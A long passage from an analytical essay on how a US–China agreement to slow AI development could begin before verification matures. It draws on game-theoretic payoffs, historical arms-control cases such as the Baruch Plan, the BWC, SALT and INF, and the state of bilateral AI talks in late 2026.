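This can happen even if neither government wants to cheat. A government that intends to comply may suspect that its rival doubts its intentions and will cheat to protect itself. A sincere promise does not remove that suspicion, because a government planning to cheat would make the same promise.

Friedman cites an estimate that puts the chance of collapse at 48 per cent, which could make the decision to join a close one. Suppose that some collapses return the state to racing, worth 0, and the others leave it cheated, worth −30. Joining is then better than racing only if fewer than about 36 per cent of collapses leave the state cheated.

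### How far the premises hold

These results depend heavily on the payoffs. If R is the value of mutual restraint, N the value of racing and S the value of complying while the rival cheats, a state that prefers mutual restraint to racing should join when

c < (R − N) / (R − S).

| Racing | Complying while the rival cheats | Join if the chance of being cheated is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 25% |
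| −10 | −30 | 50% |
| −20 | −30 | 75% |
| 0 | −10 | 50% |
| 0 | −90 | 10% |

Every row sets mutual restraint at 10. A government that thinks racing is nearly as bad as being cheated can accept very imperfect verification. According to an article in Lawfare, a state that comes second in an AI race could face annihilation if a war followed. A state that refuses an agreement for fear of that outcome still faces the risk, because it could also lose the open race.

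The value a state places on racing depends on how likely it thinks it is to win. If the winner gets 30 and the loser −30, racing is worth 0 to two equally matched states. A state with a 75 per cent chance of winning would value the race at 15, which is more than the 10 it would get from mutual restraint, so it would turn down even a perfectly verified agreement. Its rival would value the race at −15 and should join at any risk below about 63 per cent. This example puts numbers on Friedman's objection about the distribution of benefits, which better inspections would not answer.

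The leader might still change its mind if it thought the race could end in disaster for everyone. If it saw a one in three chance of a disaster as bad as losing, the value of racing would fall from 15 to 0, and it would again join at any risk below 25 per cent. Its willingness to sign could therefore depend as much on how likely it thinks an AI disaster is as on how good the monitoring is.

How much risk a state can accept also depends on whether an early lead would last. The reviewer of Plan A asks whether the race is winner-takes-all, or whether the winners become trillionaires while those who finish third become billionaires. In the second case, being cheated is disappointing but survivable, so a state can take more risk. *Freeing Thucydides* adds that if one state came close to a decisive advantage, the others would have a reason to negotiate with it or threaten it while they still could.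 That might stop the leader from gaining complete control, but threats between nuclear powers are a dangerous way to make up for failed enforcement.

Early cheating may also be too slow to matter. In the estimates discussed earlier, projects using hidden chips took anywhere from under two years to more than a decade, depending on the goal and the pace of algorithmic progress. Most such projects would still be running when enforcement improved. Weak early enforcement is a much more serious obstacle to starting an agreement if a state can make a decisive gain in months, perhaps by diverting a large declared site or stealing a finished model.

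Enforcement might not be weak at first. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods would already make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. Inspectors would work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. The argument is plausible for large declared sites, where many employees would have to keep the secret, but less reassuring for undeclared ones. This approach also requires states to accept the most intrusive inspections first.

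Enforcement could also weaken later, relative to what the parties need. If the stock of chips grows as Plan A allows, the time available to respond to a violation shrinks, so p and q could fall even as the instruments get better. Waiting for AI systems that can enforce the agreement is also risky. The reviewer of Plan A, discussing a near-total ban on AI research, suggests that there is probably only a modest interval between AI becoming able to enforce a tenfold slowdown and the slowdown coming too late. Governments that insisted on mature enforcement before signing might miss that interval.

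Restraint does not always have to be mutual. *America First*, an online essay, discusses whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. If the US lead were large enough, a short pause would not depend on Chinese restraint. But the pause would use up some of that lead, so the case for mutual restraint would return as China caught up.

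States have also restrained each other without inspectors. At the start of the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing cities for fear of retaliation. According to Lamberth and Scharre, that restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. It had lasted for a time because each side could see a violation immediately and retaliate in kind, which would not be possible with a secret AI training run.

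Fearon is cautious about claiming that commitment problems often rule out every possible bargain. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but he finds no sign that they expected one side to attack whatever settlement the diplomats reached. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the range of workable agreements. Weak early enforcement may likewise rule out the most ambitious AI agreements while leaving some limited ones possible.

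### Whether China would cheat

Some critics think the chance of Chinese cheating is close to 100 per cent. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that China has long accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations. They say American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, but the Communist Party would make sure its own side did not. They compare this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under Cold War arms control. They also think China wants an agreement because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, and would gain if everyone else slowed down.

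They consider meaningful verification almost impossible against such a government. The same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find nothing different to count. According to a footnote, Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of the authors. The argument is good against rules on how people use a finished model, but much weaker against a cap on training, which inspectors would check by counting chips and operations.

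Plan A's supporters accept that China might cheat, and the agreement is designed with that in mind. The second worked example also shows that if the United States were sure China would try to cheat, it should demand better enforcement, but not necessarily reject every agreement. It should refuse until fewer than a quarter of attempts could succeed, which means a pq above 0.75. The example reaches that level in its fourth year.

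China has reasons both to cheat and to comply because it is behind the United States. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is currently losing the race. If so, it would have a lot to lose if the United States caught it cheating and started racing again. But a state that is behind also gains the most from a secret project that closes the gap. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely Chinese leaders think they are to be caught.

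The historical comparisons are also less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Allied inspectors reported many German violations of the Versailles disarmament terms in the 1920s, and Hitler announced his rearmament in 1935. The Allies knew enough to justify a response but did little. The American and Chinese governments each have reasons to doubt the other's promises. China could point out that the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

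Dodge and Hochberg's strongest point is that an American violation would be easier to discover than a Chinese one, because the United States has independent courts, an investigative press and companies whose employees can resign and talk. Identical inspection rights might therefore give China more assurance than the United States. American negotiators would have grounds to ask for deeper access in China, which Chinese negotiators would probably resist.

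### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union argued about who should bear the risk during the first stage of nuclear disarmament. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Under it, an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining to power generation, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

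Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out detailed controls separately, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Security Council.

Each side's proposal left the other at risk during the transition. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan never took effect.

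An AI agreement could raise the same dispute. China might want American companies to slow down or share their algorithms before it opened its data centres, while the United States might want to finish counting Chinese chips first. Both could sincerely want the completed agreement and still disagree about the order of the steps.

Weak early enforcement was only part of the reason the Baruch Plan failed. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he might have refused foreign control of Soviet mines and factories on any timetable. The Soviet Union also expected to be outvoted in any authority where it had no veto. The reviewer of Plan A thinks the Baruch Plan "wasn't hopelessly far from working", which seems generous. But the reviewer also worries about how long it took to reach a nuclear deal. The first agreements to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons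 came in 1972, after 26 years of competition.

The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years. The monopoly did not bring permanent dominance, which is evidence that an early lead does not always last. An AI lead might be more durable if the leading system could speed up the development of its successors, which an atomic bomb cannot do.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

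Weak enforcement does not always stop an agreement from starting. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975 with no inspectors and no routine way to check compliance. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States could accept this because it expected to lose little if others cheated. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. His advisers saw limited military use for them, and nuclear weapons already gave the United States a powerful deterrent. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. In the terms of the second worked example, the loss from being cheated was far smaller than 30.

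The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons, and the wider programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior official who left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had stopped their own weapons work. If his account is right, the lack of verification made the violation easier for its participants to commit and to justify.

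In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to check. Western governments learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the biological weapons programme in 1992, about twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

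Lamberth and Scharre count the ban on biological weapons among the successful absolute bans, and credit its simplicity. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, although most members seem to have complied and the convention helped to make biological weapons disreputable. The countries that complied came to little harm because the Soviet Union never used its arsenal to gain a decisive advantage. A state that kept an AI agreement while its rival cheated for twenty years might fare much worse.

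Members did not add verification after the convention took effect either. They began negotiating a system of declarations and inspections in 1995, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch violators and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The convention still has no inspectors, so governments that sign an AI agreement hoping to add verification later would need a way to make sure they do.

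## Ways to begin an agreement before verification is mature

Governments have options between a fully verified treaty and no treaty. They could begin with limits they can already check, add stricter ones as verification tools improve, or accept crude inspections in the meantime. They could also test the tools together before signing anything, or try to reduce what a country gains by cheating early. Each option leaves a different gap in the first years.

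| Way to begin | Needed on the first day | Left unprotected | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what is already visible | Satellites and a list of large sites | What the chips do, and better algorithms | Competition moves to whatever the limit omits |
| Proceed in stages | Agreed steps, and a test for moving between them | Everything that belongs to a later stage | One side stops at a stage that suits it |
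| Inspect crudely at once | Inspectors with access, or a shutdown | Hidden sites, and secrets at the inspected ones | Governments tire of the cost, or inspectors leave too soon |
| Test the tools jointly first | Engineers, test sites and permission to cooperate | Everything, because no limit applies yet | The research continues and no agreement follows |
| Reduce the reward for cheating | Something to share, or something to lose | States facing a rival that expects a decisive win | Shared technology helps the cheat |

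### Limiting what satellites can already see

The first agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons involved no on-site inspections. The SALT I talks ended in 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and a five-year freeze on launchers (missile silos on land and launch tubes on submarines). Negotiators chose launchers because satellites could count them. The freeze did not cover warheads, which satellites could not see.

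Both sides also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers. When the Soviet Union complained about shelters covering American silos during construction, the United States cut the shelters' size by about half. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues borrows the ABM Treaty's wording on satellites. An AI agreement could go further and ban underground data centres or disguised cooling equipment, making concealment itself a breach.

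Large construction projects give plenty of warning. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. It never finished the radar, so the six years of argument did little military harm.

The freeze on launchers was less successful because both countries put more warheads on each missile. The largest Soviet missile eventually carried ten. The number of warheads rose steeply while both sides stayed within the launcher limits.

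A freeze on large data centres could fail in a similar way. Suppose the parties agreed that for five years they would build no new site above 60 megawatts, roughly enough for 50,000 H100s, and add no power to existing ones. Performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so an existing site that replaced all its chips would have about ten times its original computing capacity by the end of the freeze. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the site could do work that would have required about 2,500 times its original capacity when the freeze began.

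The 1979 SALT II treaty partly avoided the need to look inside missiles. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having several, whatever it actually carried. An AI agreement could similarly count every data hall with fast cables between its racks as a training site, whatever its owner says it is for. To avoid the limit, an owner would have to build a hall that could not train large models efficiently. Inspectors could confirm the layout in one visit, but they would still need to guard against later rewiring.

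A visible limit is a good way to slow the growth of hardware, including the stock of chips that would make a later breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. It would do little to constrain a state that already had enough chips.

### Unlocking each stage with a working check

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages that could lead to the full agreement they propose. They call this a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it as the best route.

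1. The American and Chinese leaders renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Both governments start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. Officials open secure channels. Each year the two sides tell each other confidentially what their most consequential systems can do, what hardware runs them and where their data centres are. They also give notice of major training runs.
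3. The two governments negotiate limits, and test methods for checking how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect, with its caps, registers and inspections.
5. Researchers use the extra time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. Governments put the solutions into practice and keep the safety measures in place.

The first three stages are easy to start because no state has to limit its training until the fourth. For the same reason, they protect nobody if the race continues during the negotiations. The sketch also has no dates and no test that the parties must pass before moving to the next stage.

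To make each stage depend on working verification, negotiators would have to write tests of whether it works. They could stage violations at real sites and see whether inspectors found them. If the gain from cheating equals the loss from a successful response, and responses succeed 60 per cent of the time, the chance of detection must exceed 83 per cent to deter cheating. Inspectors would have to find 17 staged violations out of 17 before the parties could be 95 per cent confident that detection had reached this level. Even then, a real violator might use a method that the testers had not thought of.

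A test can also stall a deal. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea would receive the key nuclear parts for its promised reactors only after the IAEA had verified how much plutonium the country had made. The agency expected this to take years, and North Korea had little reason to start before the reactors were nearly ready. Construction fell far behind, and the framework collapsed before either side had completed the exchange.

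Events unrelated to verification can stop a staged process too. Carter signed SALT II in June 1979, but asked the Senate to put off its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. The treaty never took effect, although both countries said they would broadly respect its limits for several years. An AI agreement might stall over Taiwan or a trade dispute even if every verification tool worked.

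The best argument for stages is that a state risks less at each one. Suppose an agreement has five yearly steps, each worth 2 to a state if both sides comply. A state that cheats at any step gains 6, but its rival then finds out and the agreement ends. Without any enforcement, the choice at each step looks like this:

| Step | Value of complying to the end | Value of cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
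| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |

In a five-step agreement, the prospect of later steps gives a state a reason to comply. No steps follow the fifth, so the state should cheat there. Its rival can foresee this and so has no reason to comply at step four. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so neither side complies even at step one.

Better enforcement in the later years would prevent this. If inspectors could defeat 90 per cent of violations by the fourth year, as in the earlier example, cheating at that point would be worth at most 0.6. Both states could expect the last two steps to hold, which would give them a reason to comply at the first. Two governments could therefore begin with weak verification if both were confident it would be strong by the end. But if either thought the verification tools would arrive late, the agreement could fail at once. This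 also depends on nobody being able to gain a lasting lead in a single early step, so the first steps would have to be small.

### Starting with inspectors and switched-off chips

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty began with its most intrusive checks. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, agreeing to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited the declared bases within 90 days of the treaty taking effect to check each side's initial count. Each side could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for another five.

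The treaty also let each country station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, so satellite images could not show which one was leaving in a closed container. American inspectors watched the gate day and night, measured large loads and used an X-ray machine to look inside missile canisters. They could also ask to have up to eight canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors did the same outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

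The arrangement survived an early dispute. In March 1990 Soviet officials moved several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides disagreed about how to operate the machine. They soon agreed on a procedure. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START.

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and inspectors there could do much the same work as those at Votkinsk. They would count the chips leaving through the exits, without needing to know how the factory makes them. Stationing 30 inspectors at each of 20 factories would take 600 people. At $130,000 a year each, the top of the range for international inspectors, their salaries would cost $78 million a year. The comparison with Votkinsk is weaker for data centres, because an unauthorised training run can take place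 entirely inside the building. Inspectors could stop anyone from removing chips, but would need other methods to tell what the chips were doing. Stationing 30 people at each of the roughly 500 data centres above 10 megawatts would take 15,000 inspectors and almost $2 billion a year, although many of those sites have few AI chips and could go without inspectors.

Scher and colleagues plan a similar sequence for their own agreement. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to chips at first, and engineers would develop tamper-resistant controls that allowed more uses with fewer visits. Their rules for sudden inspections of suspected sites are less demanding. A state would have to open a site within 24 hours, but only after the governing council had agreed by consensus, which the INF Treaty did not require. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its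 own territory.

Governments could also switch chips off, which is simple to check, but they would have to switch off a great many. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that shutting down 90 per cent of AI research chips would stretch a one-year intelligence explosion to six years. The owners would lose any income from those chips, and could restart them quickly if the agreement collapsed. Storing essential cables elsewhere under joint seal would slow the restart somewhat.

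A less costly measure is to unplug the cables between racks, so that the chips can answer users but cannot easily train a large model together. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, this could slow training quickly, but its author would be confident of a substantial effect with today's algorithms only if inspectors could meet at least one of three standards:

- tests that account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation, or for their memory to a similar standard;
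- memory wipes every few minutes;
- reruns of outputs that reduce the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 per cent.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Amodo Design estimates that wiping a tray of chips would take 43 minutes, even without disks, which falls well short of the second requirement. Crude methods can therefore show that a site is off, but cannot yet show that a working site is running only finished models.

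Relaxing the checks is also risky. The INF Treaty reduced inspections on a fixed schedule, without testing whether the parties still needed them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have caught the missile, since another manufacturer made it, but the right to inspect at short notice might at least have given the United States a way to press its suspicions. In an AI agreement, the parties could keep resident inspectors until the replacement tools had passed their tests. A state that disliked the intrusion would then have a reason to help finish the tools.

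### Testing the tools before there is a treaty

Governments can work on verification together before they decide whether to limit AI. American and Soviet scientists worked together on verifying nuclear tests in 1988, before their governments had agreed on the final rules. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) looked for AI research that rivals could share without advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information or giving each other opportunities to do harm. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, they conclude that verification mechanisms are particularly suitable.

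On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers from China and Western countries. The researchers first consider how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check, then discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These correspond roughly to methods covered earlier. Inspectors and auditors provide oversight, cryptographic methods supply proofs, and taps or secure chips build the checks into the infrastructure. A real system would mix them, because somebody has to guard the taps and check that the proof covers the right computation.

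Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. This may be the most valuable part of their work, given how few people in mainland China seem to work on treaty verification. Chinese interest extends beyond this paper. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong favours a joint scientific effort to make AI safety verifiable without exposing model weights.

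In joint testing, a team that finds a way to defeat a network tap may prefer to keep it secret in case its government later wants to cheat. Suppose a device has 20 serious flaws, and an American and a Chinese team each have an independent 60 per cent chance of finding any one of them. If both teams report everything they find, about three flaws remain. If the Chinese team reports nothing, the Americans miss about eight, and China knows about nearly five of those. The same would be true in reverse. Including teams from third countries and rewarding people who report flaws would reduce the problem, but neither could prove that a government had held nothing back.

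An analyst writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that binding agreements with "real teeth" are possible now and recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes progress on its own. This avoids the delays of joint projects and would suit research on testing models. It would suit verification equipment less well, because each side might build a tool that the other refuses to install.

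Neither state has to limit anything while they jointly research and test verification tools. Research could become a substitute for an agreement, especially for governments that want to look cooperative while giving up little. Joint testing is worth starting immediately, but it does not protect anyone until the parties use the tools.

### Reducing the reward for early cheating

If verification is weak at first, negotiators can try to change what a state would gain or lose by cheating. In the earlier example, the first year's checks defeated only 20 per cent of violations, so they would deter a state only if it would lose more than four times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding. The parties could move closer to that ratio by sharing research and the benefits of AI, or by giving each side control over something the other values.

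Sharing research reduces the advantage of a secret discovery, because a state that already has its rival's best methods gains less by working alone. But a covert project would also receive the shared methods. Sharing is safest for work that helps people control or inspect AI systems without making those systems much more capable.

Sharing benefits gives countries more to lose if they are expelled. Scher and colleagues include pooled resources in their second stage, so that a country could profit from advances in AI without paying for its own full programme. A government that relied on the pool for medicines or scientific research would lose access to them if it were expelled for cheating. Shared benefits could attract many smaller countries, but would have less effect on the United States or China, since each could build its own systems and might expect far more from winning the race.

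Nuclear history shows that a country can use technology shared for peaceful purposes to develop weapons. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made plutonium in the reactor and used it in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called peaceful. AI developers could limit this risk by offering access to a finished model over the internet and withholding the weights, because they could later withdraw the access.

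Mutual vulnerability, as in Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction, is harder to arrange on the first day. Scher and colleagues mention similar ways to discourage a state from leaving their agreement, including switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but their draft uses none of them. Instead, it requires a departing state to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters, though they acknowledge such barriers are difficult in practice.

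The switches need chips that both rivals trust, which nobody has built yet, and data centres within a rival's reach would take years to build. Mutual vulnerability could therefore support an agreement after a few years, but it would come too late to help start one. At first, each state would have to rely on ordinary threats, such as imposing trade sanctions or resuming the AI race.

### What the American companies and their staff have asked for

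The most prominent proposals of 2026 focused on preparing to slow AI development. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to the Washington think tank IFP. The signatories did not need to agree on a cap or a date, which probably helped attract so many. But the government could do everything the letter asked without placing any limit on AI development.

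In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and called for a global slowdown in developing advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The Indian news agency ANI reported in September that Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

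The embedded evaluators resemble resident inspectors and could give people practice at checking a company's work without publishing its secrets. But they would come from an organisation the company had accepted, so China would have little reason to rely on their reports unless it could choose some of the evaluators or repeat their checks.

On 3 December, American companies set deadlines for carrying out a voluntary pledge they had made with the White House. They would hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that independent committees of their boards would try to meet by the January date to assess compliance, and that the companies would coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. These measures could produce useful auditing standards,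 but they do not restrict how much computing power a company uses or give another country any right to check.

### US–China talks up to December 2026

The two governments have moved through parts of MIRI's first two stages, in no particular order. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces their dialogue on AI to the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), he kept export controls on chips out of it. Trump and Xi agreed to the system later that month.

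In a 10 November speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

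A warning channel needs little verification, because a state would use it to volunteer information. It could prevent officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it would not reveal a project that a government wanted to hide, and a state might not report an embarrassing accident. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from an American research institute, would add technical subgroups and a joint review after each incident. It adapts the format of existing US–China military talks on safety at sea and would introduce the parts in phases. Joint reviews would give engineers from both countries some experience examining disputed evidence together.

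Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments have described the new understanding differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites more general wording from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying the countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*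 from Centrum.cz.

Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. Neither has published a way to check compliance, and it is unclear what counts as human involvement. The agreement might let an officer approve a whole operation and leave software to choose the targets, or it might require an officer to confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

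SALT's negotiators began with objects that satellites could count, whereas the Shenzhen understanding covers decisions that almost nobody outside a military headquarters can see. A drone strike looks the same from a distance whether an officer considered it for an hour or approved it in two seconds. Armed forces could keep sealed records of each approval, with hashes to prevent later changes, and let investigators examine them after an incident. They would probably resist, because the records would reveal how they fight. The understanding may still hold because both governments have their own reasons to keep commanders in charge, but that also makes it weak evidence that they could agree on limits that either would badly want to break.

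Other signals were mixed. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. This makes it harder to offer China shared computing power as a reward for compliance, although records of who rents the chips could later help a verifier. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders wanted AI regulations. But VOA reports that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

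By early December neither government had announced a shared register of chips, advance notice of large training runs or a joint test of verification equipment. The first two would require them to reveal sensitive information. A joint test would reveal less, because engineers could run it on a rented rack with an openly available model. IFP recommends using the existing dialogue to prepare verification measures together. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could approve a joint test without first agreeing to limit AI.
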